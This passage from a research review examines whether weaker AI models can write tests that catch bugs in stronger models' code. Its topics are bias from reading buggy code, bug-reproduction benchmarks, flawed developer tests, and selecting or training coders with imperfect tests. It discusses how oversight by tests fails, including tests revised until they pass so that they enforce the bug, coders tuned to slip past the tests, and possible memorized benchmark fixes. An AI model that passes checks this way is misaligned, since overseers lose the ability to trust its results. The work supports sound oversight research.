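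Filling in the grid is laborious because strong coders make so few mistakes. Collecting 100 wrong programs from a coder that fails 2% of the time takes about 5,000 attempts. Many of the 100 will also repeat the same mistake, and a test writer that happens to catch it will look much better than it is. To deal with repeats, *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) arranges wrong programs and tests in a table, with a 1 wherever a program fails a test and a 0 wherever it passes. If two programs each fail only tests 1 and 2, and a third fails only test 3, the table has three rows but only two independent patterns. The paper uses the number of independent patterns (the table's rank) to decide how many wrong programs to keep, and an algorithm then picks a varied set of that size. The method still misses any mistake that no test in the table exposes.

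No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have filled in such a grid. Deng and colleagues come closest to having the data. The five models that wrote programs for USACO-Judge also wrote tests for it, so their results should contain a full five-by-five grid. But they have broken down verdicts by coder for only one test writer, ARBITER.

An older study, *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, covers part of a grid of test writers and coders and uses a different measure. Ma and colleagues, a different team from the one behind TCGBench, had four models from 2023 and 2024 write many programs for each task. Two test writers, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and an 8-billion-parameter version that the team had trained to write tests, then wrote tests to pick one program per task. The table compares this with picking a program at random. The "wrong picks corrected" columns,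 calculated from the published accuracies, give the net improvement as a share of the random picks that were wrong, with the larger test writer first.

| Coder | HumanEval+: random pick correct | Wrong picks corrected | MBPP+: random pick correct | Wrong picks corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 40%, 40% | 49.2% | 32%, 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.8% | 37%, 32% | 70.5% | 18%, 18% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7% | 18%, 19% | 69.3% | 8%, 10% |
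| GPT-4o-mini | 83.0% | 15%, 20% | 71.6% | 12%, 13% |

The tests corrected a much larger share of the weakest coder's errors than of the strongest coder's, as expected if stronger coders leave subtler bugs. But this share is only a rough measure of how often the tests detect bugs. Tests can correct a wrong pick only if the coder also wrote a correct program for the same task, and a coder whose attempts vary a lot gives them more chances to do so. The pattern did not hold on 168 contest-style problems from LiveCodeBench, where the trained test writer corrected about 4% of the weakest coder's wrong picks and 7% of GPT-4o-mini's, probably because the weakest coder seldom wrote a correct program.

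The table also contains a hint that models from the same family share errors. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B were about equally good at these tasks, but tests by the two Llama models corrected roughly twice as many of GPT-3.5's wrong picks as of Llama 3 70B's. This would happen if Llama models misread the same task descriptions. But Llama 3 8B, also a Llama model, gained the most of all, and on the LiveCodeBench problems the tests helped Llama 3 70B more than GPT-3.5. The difference may instead be because GPT-3.5 wrote more varied programs. A third row, with tests by an OpenAI model for the same four coders, would show whether the Llama test writers were at a disadvantage on Llama's own errors or whether those errors were harder for any test writer to catch.

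## Should the test writer see the code it is testing?

A weaker model can write its tests from the specification alone, or it can read the program first. Reading the program helps it choose inputs. For example, the line `result[-1][1] = end` in the faulty interval function can suggest trying a case where the earlier interval ends later, such as [1,10], [2,3]. But the test also needs an expected output, and a model that has just read a function tends to write down what the function does. It traces the loop and puts [1,3] in the test instead of [1,10], so the faulty function passes.

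### Tests written before and after the code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which faulty code made models' tests worse at detecting bugs. Five models wrote ten Python programs for each task in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. The researchers discarded correct programs, programs that crashed and programs that failed more than half of the reference tests. For each task, they kept the remaining program that failed the fewest tests, so the bugs were fairly hard to expose. A suite detected a bug only if the faulty program failed a test that the reference solution passed.

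Models that saw only the task description detected 25% of the bugs. When they wrote their tests in the same conversation as the faulty program, they detected about 14%. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost relative to the tests it wrote from the description alone.

| Model | Code shown next to the description | Tests written after the code in one conversation | Code shown, and the model questions its own tests |
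|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 | 11.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 7.6 |

Every loss was statistically significant. Asking the models to reason step by step before writing tests still left an average loss of 13.4 points. GPT-5-mini, which reasons by default, lost about as much as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which ran without reasoning. Once the models could see the code, they hardly seemed to use the description, losing only another 1.9 points without it.

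The tests written from the description often triggered the fewest bugs of any group, yet they detected the most. Reading the code therefore probably helped the models choose inputs but hurt them more by leading them to write wrong expected outputs. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check the expected outputs directly, but they ruled out two other explanations. Line coverage was almost the same with and without the code. The number of tests doesn't explain the gap either, because Claude Haiku found more bugs with 4,374 tests written from the description alone than with the 7,789 it wrote when it questioned its own work.

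On MBPP, tests written from three deliberately weakened versions of the task descriptions still beat tests written with the code in view by 10.6 to 14.0 points. But even the best group missed three quarters of the bugs. The same model wrote the program and the tests, so it could misread a task both times even without seeing the code.

### A model's own code and other models' code

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* that models were misled less by their own programs than by programs from elsewhere. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, 470 short tasks. For each task they picked one wrong program at random from those the models had written. Averaged over the three task collections, 72% of the tests written from the description alone were right, meaning that a correct program passed them. Also showing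 the models a correct program raised that to 74%, and showing them the wrong program instead lowered it to 47%.

Detection fell much less, from 69% of the wrong programs when the models saw only the description to 63% when they also saw the wrong program. Most of those bugs were easy, and a suite needs only one good test to catch an easy bug. Konstantinou and colleagues excluded the easy bugs, which is probably why they found a much larger loss.

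Huang and colleagues then measured how much less accurate each model's tests were when it saw a wrong program instead of a correct one. The gap was 17.1 points for programs produced elsewhere and 8.5 points for the model's own. The smaller gap doesn't show that models check their own programs well, because a model that wrote a wrong program may have already misunderstood the task. Its tests would then have been partly wrong even without the code, so seeing the code would lower their accuracy less.

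The results behind these averages are also noisy. On one collection, CodeLlama wrote tests that were 42 points *more* accurate after seeing its own wrong programs than after seeing its own correct ones. The programs from elsewhere came from a mixture of models, so the 17.1 points don't measure how a stronger model's program affects a weaker model's tests.

### Replacing the code with a description

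Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, criticised another of Huang and colleagues' measures, which counted every test that a buggy program passes as a sign that the code had misled the model. Most tests exercise parts of the program that work, and in Zhao and colleagues' data, 94% of the tests that passed on a buggy program also passed on the fixed one. They therefore counted a test as misguided only if it passed on the buggy version and failed on the fixed one, and as effective if it failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one.

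One study used 11 models and 318 Java methods from public projects, each method in a buggy and a fixed version. One method should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters. The buggy version treats them as unequal if Java stores them as different types of object. A model that saw the buggy code wrote a test expecting "not equal".

Their remedy is to have a model read the method and describe in words what it is meant to do, then write tests from that description with the code removed from the prompt. In a stronger version, the model first looks for mistakes and missing safeguards in the method, then describes the corrected behaviour. The table gives averages per model.

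| What the model saw when writing tests | Misguided tests | Effective tests | Methods whose bug the tests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 138 | 104 | 45 |
| Neither code nor description | 64 | 95 | 55 |
| Description only | 113 | 187 | 73 |
| Description and buggy code | 146 | 122 | 52 |
| Description only, written after looking for mistakes | 87 | 230 | 87 |
| Buggy code, with an instruction to look for mistakes first | 174 | 138 | 54 |

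The better description more than doubled the number of effective tests and nearly doubled the number of bugs caught. When the models were given the fixed code, which a real tester never has, they wrote 304 effective tests and 16 misguided ones, so the better description recovered about 60% of the lost effective tests. Leaving the buggy code in the prompt undid most of the gain. Telling a model to look for mistakes while leaving the code in the prompt produced the most misguided tests, which suggests that a warning isn't enough and the code has to be removed.

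On programs without bugs, hiding the code from the test writer barely raised the false alarm rate. False alarms made up 39% of the tests written from descriptions and 37% of those written from the code. Both rates are far too high for an overseer.

Zhao and colleagues also read the descriptions that two of the models wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the correct behaviour for 198 of the 318 methods, repeated the bug for 48 and did neither for 72. Its tests caught 40% of the bugs when the description was correct, 19% when it did neither and 13% when it repeated the bug. A correct description helped a lot, but its tests still missed most of the bugs. The methods come from well-known public projects, and models may recover the intended behaviour of such code more easily than that of new code.

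Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey of 95 sources, that text written from buggy code still derives from that code, even if the test writer never sees the code. A description like this is therefore not an independent specification, and an overseer who has a real specification should start from that instead.

Repeated revision can make the bias worse. Zhao and colleagues returned error messages to the models for three rounds. The models that saw the buggy code gained 18 effective tests and 32 misguided ones, while those that saw the description gained 36 effective tests and 18 misguided ones. Many test generators keep a test only if the program passes it, so they discard every test that exposes a bug. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* planted bugs in 145 past code changes to three Python projects and had a model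 revise its tests until they passed. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the planted bug. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it, and a typical test generator would have discarded those.

### Why contest hackers read the program

This seems to conflict with contest hacking, where hackers often have to read a program to break it. In the earlier network program example, the problem statement contains no hint of the failing case, because the case arises from a shortcut that one programmer chose.

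The hacker, though, can't get the expected output wrong, because the contest site supplies it. The models in Shi and colleagues' CodeHacker system and in Deng and colleagues' tests were also given the expected output. So reading the code helps when the expected output comes from somewhere else, and does harm when the model has to supply it.

The smaller Qwen model that Prasad and colleagues tested chose better inputs when it saw the program but got more expected outputs wrong.

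Reading the code also helps only a tester that understands it. Most of the models that Yang and colleagues tested did worse when they could see the program, unlike the human experts. In CodeHacker, removing the module that analyses the program lowered the hack success rate only from 51.4% to 49.9%, although the rest of the system still aimed its inputs at one submission.

Hiding the code entirely can also weaken tests, because written requirements can leave out details the test writer needs. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had agents write tests using 5,086 requirements from eight open-source projects, with the code that implements them hidden. With the best combination of model and agent, the project's real code passed 82.8% of the tests, but only 33.8% of the tests also caught every mutant that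 the developers' own test caught. In at least nine out of ten of the tests that passed but missed some of those mutants, the requirement had left the setup unclear or the expected outcome unstated, so following it exactly wouldn't have been enough.

A middle option is to let the tester run the program but not read it, as in the coder–tester experiment by Hamdi and colleagues.

### Specification first, code second

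These results point to an order of work that should keep most of the benefit of reading and avoid most of the harm.

For the interval problem, the tester starts with the specification alone. It writes down the rules, including the one about shared endpoints, works out a few small cases and writes the slow program that lists every covered point. It opens the coder's function only after that. It sees that the function keeps the later interval's end and looks for a legal input where that could matter, such as [1,10], [2,3]. The slow program gives the expected output, [1,10], but the coder's function returns [1,3]. Because the two disagree, the tester goes back to the specification to see which is right.

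A program that the tester wrote before reading the coder's function is useful here because reading the function can't change what the program returns. If the tester has to work out an expected output by reasoning, it should do so in a fresh conversation that contains the specification and the input but not the coder's function or its output. Seeing the output [1,3] may sway the tester as easily as reading the loop, though none of these studies measured that separately.

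Parts of this procedure appeared in earlier work. *Nuances are the Key* (2023) ran each input through several programs that ChatGPT had written separately. If their outputs all matched, it used that output as the expected one for the program under test. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Tricky Bugs*, chose inputs on which model-written variants of a program gave different outputs, and built the expected outputs from the variants' answers. When they asked a model directly for inputs and expected outputs in complex cases, only 6.3% of the tests were any good.

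Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence. Konstantinou and colleagues compared tests written with and without the code, and left specification-first prompting for future work. Zhao and colleagues removed the code after the first step and did not bring it back to choose inputs. Hamidi and colleagues came fairly close. They had models rewrite the expected outputs without seeing the code, but chose the inputs by coverage or mutation score, not by reading the program for weak spots.

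A proper test would compare three groups on the same programs: one given only the specification, one given everything at once, and one that follows the sequence. It would need both correct and incorrect programs, since a tester looking for faults may also report some that don't exist.

### A weaker tester and a convincing program

No study here gave a weaker model a stronger model's program and measured how much the program influenced the weaker model's tests. An overseer therefore has to infer what to expect, and the evidence is mixed.

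Weaker testers might be slightly less likely to be misled by buggy code. In Zhao and colleagues' data, models that wrote more effective tests from fixed code also tended to write more misguided tests from buggy code (the correlation was 0.90 for the number of tests and 0.72 for the share). This could be because a model has to understand a program before it can copy the program's behaviour into a test. However, Huang and colleagues found no strong link between how well a model codes and how easily code misleads it. A strong coder's program may also have clear names and comments that state the wrong rule, which even a weak tester can copy. None of these studies varied the comments.

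A strong coder's wrong program is usually almost right. When Huang and colleagues showed GPT-4 wrong programs that were closer to the correct one, the accuracy of its tests on HumanEval rose slightly, from 75.7% to 78.1%. So a nearly correct program would lead the test writer to the right output for most inputs. But it would also lead it to the wrong output for the few inputs that expose the bug, and those inputs barely affect average accuracy.

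The biggest worry is that a tester is usually right to defer to the stronger coder. In the earlier example of 314 disagreements, a tester that always changed its expected output to match the stronger program would have been right in 294 cases but would have caught none of the 20 wrong programs. Better judgment about who is probably right makes this problem worse, because deferring is more likely to be correct when the coder is stronger.

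A weaker tester should therefore fix its expected outputs before it sees the program or its results, and should not be able to edit them afterwards. When the program's output differs from the expected one, the tester can shrink the input as far as possible and pass the case to a person or another model to settle from the specification. This is a lot of work for a few bugs, but a tester that settles these cases itself in the coder's favour will find none.

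## Do the findings hold in real software projects?

A contest problem specifies on one page what the program must do. In a software project, the closest equivalent is often an issue report, in which a user describes something that went wrong. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima et al., 2026) contains 1,963 such issues from 51 projects in eight programming languages. The issue descriptions average 178 words, and the projects average 448,000 lines of code. The rest of the specification is scattered across documentation, existing tests and the maintainers' habits.

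Even a careful bug report can leave out what a test needs. A user of Day.js, a JavaScript library for dates, reported that it gave the wrong relative time for a certain date, and included both the date and the expected output. To reproduce the bug, a test must also set a fixed current time and switch on the right plugins, which the report left implicit.

A test can also be wrong because it accepts only one of several valid implementations. In a test for Jackson Databind, a Java library, a coding agent reused one of the project's helper functions. The helper checks for a particular error message that the issue didn't require, so the test failed even after the maintainers had fixed the bug.

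New tests must also build and run alongside a project's existing tests. Catch2, a testing tool for C++, has a test that runs many others together and compares their combined output with a saved copy. When an agent added four correct tests for a reported bug, the combined output changed and the existing test failed.

### Tests that reproduce a bug

A bug-reproducing test fails on the code before a fix and passes on the code after it. The failure shows that the test triggers the bug, and the pass shows that it accepts at least one correct program. A regression test checks that later changes don't break something that used to work. A bug-reproducing test becomes one when developers keep it in the project's suite, where it will fail if the bug comes back.

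Labelling a test this way requires the fix, which an overseer doesn't have. Even a test that passes on that fix might reject a different fix that is just as good.

### When the test writer has seen the fix

Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write tests for 29 old bugs in Python projects. For each bug, a keyword search gave the model up to three documents drawn from the bug's description, the surrounding code and the code change that fixed it. The model's tests caught 20 of the 29 bugs, or 69%. The developers' existing tests caught five, or 17%.

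The sample is too small for fine distinctions, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, running from about 51% to 83% for the model's tests and from about 8% to 35% for the human ones.

A better explanation is that the model had seen the answer, while the developers wrote their tests before the bug was known or independently of it. Developers also tend to fix the bugs their tests catch before anyone else sees them, so a collection of past bugs is mostly ones that the existing tests missed. And the researchers kept only bugs for which the repository already contained a failing test, so somebody, presumably a person, had written a test that exposed each one. Those tests would score higher than 69%.

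Vathana and colleagues say much of this themselves, and add that a fair comparison would give human testers the same information. They expect the model to lose its advantage without the retrieved documents, but they don't report how it performs on the 29 bugs without them. An overseer may learn more from the nine bugs that the model missed even though it could look up the repair.

### When the test writer has an issue report

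An issue report describes a problem and often how to trigger it, but usually not where the fault is. *Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers* (Kang, 2022) presented LIBRO, a system that used such reports to reproduce 251 of 750 bugs (33%) in Java projects.

SWT-Bench, published in 2024, sets the same task for Python projects and has become the standard benchmark. It counts an issue as reproduced if at least one of the model's tests fails before the developers' fix and passes after it, and no test fails after the fix. Its leaderboard includes results for one agent, SWE-agent, with several models of that period. The agent reproduced 0.7% of the issues with Mixtral 8x22B, 2.5% with Claude 3 Haiku, 9.8% with GPT-4o mini and 15.9% with GPT-4. By March 2026, a test generator built on Mistral's Devstral 2 led with 89.1%, and the runner-up had reached 52.5%.

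The software around the model also affects the results, and it affects some models more than others. In *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026) ran a weaker and a stronger OpenAI model with two systems. OpenHands lets the model explore the project freely. AssertFlip has the model write a test that passes on the buggy code, which shows that the test builds and runs, and then reverses what the test expects. For the faulty interval function, it would first write a test that expects [1,10], [2,3] to give [1,3], and then change the test to fail on that output. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many of the tests reproduced the bug.

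| System | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| AssertFlip | 43 of 71 | 218 of 263 |
| OpenHands | 16 of 196 | 282 of 464 |

The stronger model produced more working tests when it could explore freely, but the weaker model did almost three times as well with the fixed procedure as with free exploration. With OpenHands, 81 of the weaker model's 180 failures were environment errors, in which the test never ran. Another 36 came from incorrect library calls.

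Filippelli and colleagues sorted all 435 failures by cause and found that the model had misunderstood what the issue required in only 19. This seems different from the contest evidence, where wrong expected outputs caused most of the problems. Issue reports often state the right behaviour explicitly, which may explain part of the difference. The stronger model's failures included more misunderstandings (15 of 227, against 4 of 208 for the weaker model), but some of the weaker model's tests failed too early for a misunderstanding to show.

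They also added one sentence of advice to the description of each of 11 issues that AssertFlip had failed on with GPT-5-mini, and it then succeeded on seven. These included all five issues with a wrong input or a wrong expected result, but only two of the six with a library error. However, the advice named the library, object or output to watch, and it came from people who had already worked out why the first attempt failed.

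The newest figures by model come from the comparison Kusama and colleagues ran in September 2026 on 340 of their issues. They tested four agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and MSWE-agent and MOpenHands, which are multilingual versions of SWE-agent and OpenHands. The table shows the share of issues reproduced, by the same definition as on SWT-Bench.

| Test writer | MSWE-agent | MOpenHands | Codex | Claude Code |
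|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.8% | 55.3% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.7% | 48.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.0% | 47.4% | 43.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 57.9% | – | 51.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 56.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | – | 65.3% |

Switching agents changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by about 44 points, while the four models that ran in MOpenHands all scored within 11 points of one another. In MOpenHands, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 24 more issues than the larger DeepSeek model and came within three points of Claude Sonnet 5, at about a thirty-fifth of the cost. In OpenHands' own comparison of nine models, the smaller Gemini 3 Flash also beat Gemini 3 Pro on average across five kinds of task and did particularly well at testing.

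Luna, which wrote some of the best tests in the finite element study, does not stand out here. GPT-6 Astra, the best test writer in that study, trails Claude Opus 5 by nine points, although the two ran in different agents. So a ranking of test writers on one kind of work may not hold for another.

All of these models did better on Python than on the whole set, in every agent. Claude Opus 5 reproduced 82.5% of the Python issues and 52.5% of the C++ ones, though these figures are rough because there were only about 40 issues per language. Most of the repository evidence on model-written tests comes from Python, so it may overstate how well models do in other languages.

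The models could usually write tests that failed on the original code, but those tests often failed on the fixed code too. Claude Opus 5, the best test writer, wrote tests that failed on the original code for 89% of the issues, but it succeeded on only 65%. In the other 24%, at least one test also failed on the fixed code. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash in MOpenHands, the same gap was 29 points. In all these cases, the tests wrongly rejected the developers' fix, unless the fix itself was faulty.

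Some faulty tests were good when first written. For Express, a JavaScript framework for web servers, an agent wrote a test that reproduced a reported bug, then revised the test to meet the project's style rules. The revised version no longer tested the reported behaviour and still failed after the bug was fixed.

### When nobody has reported a bug

An overseer who checks new code has no issue report to start from. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) built *TestExplora*, a benchmark for this situation, with 2,389 tasks drawn from 1,552 past bug fixes in 482 Python projects. They rolled each project back to before the fix and hid the report and the patch. The model received the functions that the developers' own test calls, along with documentation of what those functions should do, and wrote tests. It counted as finding the bug if at least one test failed on the old code and passed on the fixed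 code.

The table shows the share of bugs found when the prompt included the code and when the model worked through one of two agents.

| Test writer | Code in the prompt | SWE-agent | Trae Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | – | – |
| o4-mini | 5.9% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 17.3% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5 | 15.2% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1% | – | – |

GPT-4o and an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters found under 2% of the bugs in a similar test. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would presumably do better. Still, the models did much worse without issue reports. GPT-5-mini reproduced most of the reported bugs in OpenHands, but found about one in six when it had only the documentation.

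These rates also overstate how well the models would catch bugs in new code. Most functions in these projects lacked adequate documentation, so the researchers had an agent write it after reading the *fixed* version of the project, which a tester of new code would not have. Even on a subset of functions that developers had documented well, GPT-5-mini's bug detection rate was 6 percentage points higher with the agent's documentation than with the developers' own.

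False alarms far outnumbered real bugs found. On the full benchmark, with the code in the prompt, GPT-5-mini wrote about 11.5 tests at a time, and 15% of them failed on the fixed code. That is nearly two bad tests per set, while the tests found a real bug in one case out of 13. When GPT-5-mini worked through SWE-agent, the share of bad tests fell to 6%.

Most of the models found more bugs when they were shown the code. GPT-5-mini's share of bugs found rose from 5.2% to 7.5% and o4-mini's from 2.6% to 5.9%, though the Qwen model's fell. This seems to contradict the finding that buggy code misleads test writers, but the documentation here described the correct behaviour in detail, which probably kept the stronger models from copying the bug into their expected outputs.

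Five attempts by GPT-5-mini in SWE-agent found 29.7% of the bugs, compared with 17.3% for one. If each attempt had an independent 17.3% chance of finding each bug, five would have found 61%. When one attempt missed a bug, the other four usually missed it too.

Newer models had similar results when they looked for bugs without tests. For *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten models then searched the old code and described the bugs they found. Agents found under 1% of the listed bugs when asked to audit a whole project at once. When the researchers gave them a few files at a time, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort found the most, 20.8%.

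Cheaper models found about as many bugs as more expensive ones. GPT-5.6 Luna at its highest effort found 17.3% of the bugs for $131, while Sol at medium effort found 16.9% for $678. The runs differed mainly in how many bugs the models reported.

Fewer than one in ten of the reports matched a listed bug, but the models were also finding real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed. A panel of models, which had to demonstrate each bug on a real input, confirmed 84% of the unmatched reports. Paina and colleagues graded a sample by hand and mostly agreed with the panel.

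The models also found similar bugs. Wrong arithmetic, wrong comparisons and similar local mistakes made up 19% of their reports but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle a kind of input the program should support made up 8% of the reports and 18% of the fixes. Even within one type of bug, reports from separate runs of Luna overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes.

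This is the best evidence from real projects that models tend to miss the same bugs, and it suggests that a second model will catch fewer additional bugs than its own score implies. But people wrote most or all of the code under review, and the models described bugs instead of writing tests, so the result doesn't show whether a weak model overlooks the mistakes a strong one makes.

### How good are the developers' own tests?

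A weaker model's tests can be useful without being perfect. The fair comparison is with tests that people write, which researchers have had reason to examine closely because of SWE-bench. This benchmark gives a model an issue from a Python project and accepts its patch if the patch passes the developers' tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 issues that people vetted.

In 2025, researchers had a language model write additional tests for these issues. They found 36 issues whose original tests were too weak and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as correct. Correcting the errors affected 41% of the entries on one of the benchmark's leaderboards and 24% of those on Verified's. The 345 is a total rather than a rate, and one weak test can add many patches to it because many systems attempt the same issues. Still, the result shows that model-written tests can catch wrong patches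 that the developers' tests miss. The model that wrote the tests would be a weak test writer by the standards of late 2026, but it may not have been weaker than the models whose patches it caught.

OpenAI audited the tests again in February 2026. According to CodeSOTA, a website that tracks AI benchmarks, 59.4% of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified had flawed tests. A flawed test can accept a wrong patch, or reject a correct one by requiring a detail that the issue never mentions. The 59.4% figure therefore doesn't measure how many patches the benchmark wrongly accepted or rejected.

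Other benchmarks have the same problem. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) reports that only 433 of the 500 Verified issues have a developers' test that suits SWT-Bench's before-and-after check. Kusama and colleagues dropped 169 of their 2,132 candidate issues because the developers' tests didn't separate the old code from the new or gave unreliable results.

Despite the flawed tests, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% on 1 September 2026. The fixes had been public for years, so some may have been in the models' training data. A model that reproduces the developers' patch from training can pass a test that would reject an equally good patch of a different design. The high scores are therefore possible whether the tests are too strict or too lax.

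Claude Opus 5 fixed 97% of the Verified issues but reproduced only 82.5% of the Python issues in the newer benchmark. These figures make fixing look easier than testing, the reverse of the result on the hardest contest problems, but they cover different issues, and the 97% may be partly due to memorization. SWT-Bench reports that how hard an issue is to fix is not correlated with how hard it is to reproduce. If that still holds, a weaker model could sometimes write a good test for an issue that a stronger model gets wrong.

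### A weaker model's tests on a stronger model's patches

No published study appears to have run a smaller model's tests on a larger model's patches in real projects and reported how many wrong patches the tests caught. The 433 issues already have a fix and a test written by developers, and many models have attempted the issues. Researchers could run a small model's tests for each issue on every strong model's patch, then have people judge the cases where those tests disagree with the developers' tests.

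When a coder is usually right, most of the patches that tests reject may be correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's tests rejected the developers' fixes in 29% of cases. If they rejected a coder's correct patches at the same rate, and the coder got 97% of its patches right, then out of 1,000 patches the tests would reject about 280 of the 970 correct ones. Even if they also caught all 30 wrong ones, about nine in ten rejections would be mistaken.

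Using Claude Opus 5 as the test writer would barely help, because its tests rejected the developers' fix for 24% of the issues. The false rejection rate would have to fall to about 3% for half of the rejections to be right. An overseer would need to separate good tests from bad ones before running them on the patch. The before-and-after check can't do this, because it needs a fix that someone already trusts.

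## What happens when a stronger model is selected or trained with a weaker model's tests?

Besides judging single programs, developers use tests to choose among a coder's many attempts at a problem, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the coder to write programs that pass. Both uses can make the coder better, but they also make a pass less trustworthy, because the wrong programs that remain are increasingly the ones the tests can't detect.

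### Picking one attempt out of many

Suppose a coder makes 100 attempts and 30 are right. If the tests pass every right program and 10% of the 70 wrong ones, 37 programs pass, and 81% of those are right. If the tests also reject a fifth of the right programs, 24 right and 7 wrong ones pass, so 77% are right. False rejections therefore do little harm here, since the overseer needs only one right program to pass. Missed bugs do more harm. If the tests pass every right program and 20% of the wrong ones, only 68% of the programs that pass are right.

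This assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, but a coder solves some problems often and others never. For example, a coder might solve half of 1,000 problems on 50% of attempts and never solve the other half. If the tests reject 99% of wrong programs and accept every right one, then with one attempt per problem, about 258 programs pass, and 250 of them (97%) are right.

Now suppose the coder makes 100 attempts per problem and keeps any one that passes. On the solvable problems, about 495 of the 500 picks are right. On each unsolvable problem, the chance that at least one wrong program passes is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, which adds about 317 wrong picks. The coder now solves almost twice as many problems, but only 61% of the programs it submits are right. The tests are as good as before, but the extra attempts give wrong programs more chances to pass.

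### When programs and tests vote together

If nobody knows which tests are right, the programs can help judge the tests. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had one model write both the programs and the tests, then ran every program on every test. It grouped the programs that passed exactly the same tests and scored each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they passed. It then picked a program from the group with the highest score.

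In one task, programs had to check whether all numbers in a list were below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests and scored 13,298. Another group of 30 programs, which wrongly allowed numbers equal to the threshold, passed 226 tests but scored only 6,780. The rule therefore chose the correct group, while counting passed tests alone would have chosen the wrong one.

Another task was to sort a list in one direction if the sum of its first and last values is odd, and in the other direction if it is even. Four programs added up the whole list instead. They passed 138 tests and scored 552, while three correct programs passed 158 tests and scored 474, so the wrong group won because it had one more program. Generating more programs wouldn't reliably fix this, because both groups would grow.

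The rule assumes that two wrong programs rarely agree by chance. For 53 of 164 problems, one of the older models in the study wrote a correct program that was outside the top group. The researchers blamed about a fifth of these cases on causes such as ambiguous descriptions and missed special cases, and the rest on the model's failure to understand the description.

CodeT still raised the share of HumanEval problems solved by OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8%. That model is long obsolete, but *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) applies CodeT's rule in reverse, to throw out invalid tests when there is no reference solution.

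### When more tests make the choice worse

A simpler rule picks the program that passes the most tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when adding tests improves this choice. Compare one right and one wrong program. On a test with the right expected output, the right program always passes and the wrong one sometimes does. On a test with a wrong expected output, the right program always fails, and the wrong program sometimes passes because it makes the same mistake as the test. Let *a* be the share of tests that are right, *b* the chance that the wrong program passes a right test, and *c* the chance that it passes a wrong test. On average, the right program's lead per test is

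*a*(1 − *b*) − (1 − *a*)*c*.

With *a* = 40%, *b* = 40% and *c* = 15%, the right program's lead is 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15, or 15 tests per hundred. So even a test writer that is wrong more often than right can pick the right program, given enough tests. But if the coder and the test writer misread the problem in the same way, *c* might be 50%. The lead is then 0.24 − 0.30 = −0.06, so the wrong program is ahead by six tests per hundred, and adding tests makes the wrong choice more certain.

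The formula assumes that the tests succeed or fail independently, so it overstates how quickly adding tests decides the outcome. The sign of the lead still matters most, and it can differ from problem to problem. Average values of *c* hide the few problems on which all the models make the same mistake.

### Small test writers and larger coders

*Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (Ma et al., 2025) applied this rule with CodeRM-8B, the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama test writer from the earlier comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote its training examples, which were checked against reference solutions, but once trained, CodeRM-8B needed neither the larger model nor reference solutions to write tests.

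It wrote 100 tests per task. For each of the three larger coders, the table shows the share of tasks solved by a randomly chosen solution, then by one chosen using the tests.

| Coder | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7% → 78.7% | 69.3% → 72.4% | 25.3% → 27.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.8% → 78.0% | 70.5% → 76.0% | 20.6% → 21.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.0% → 86.4% | 71.6% → 75.2% | 34.8% → 39.2% |

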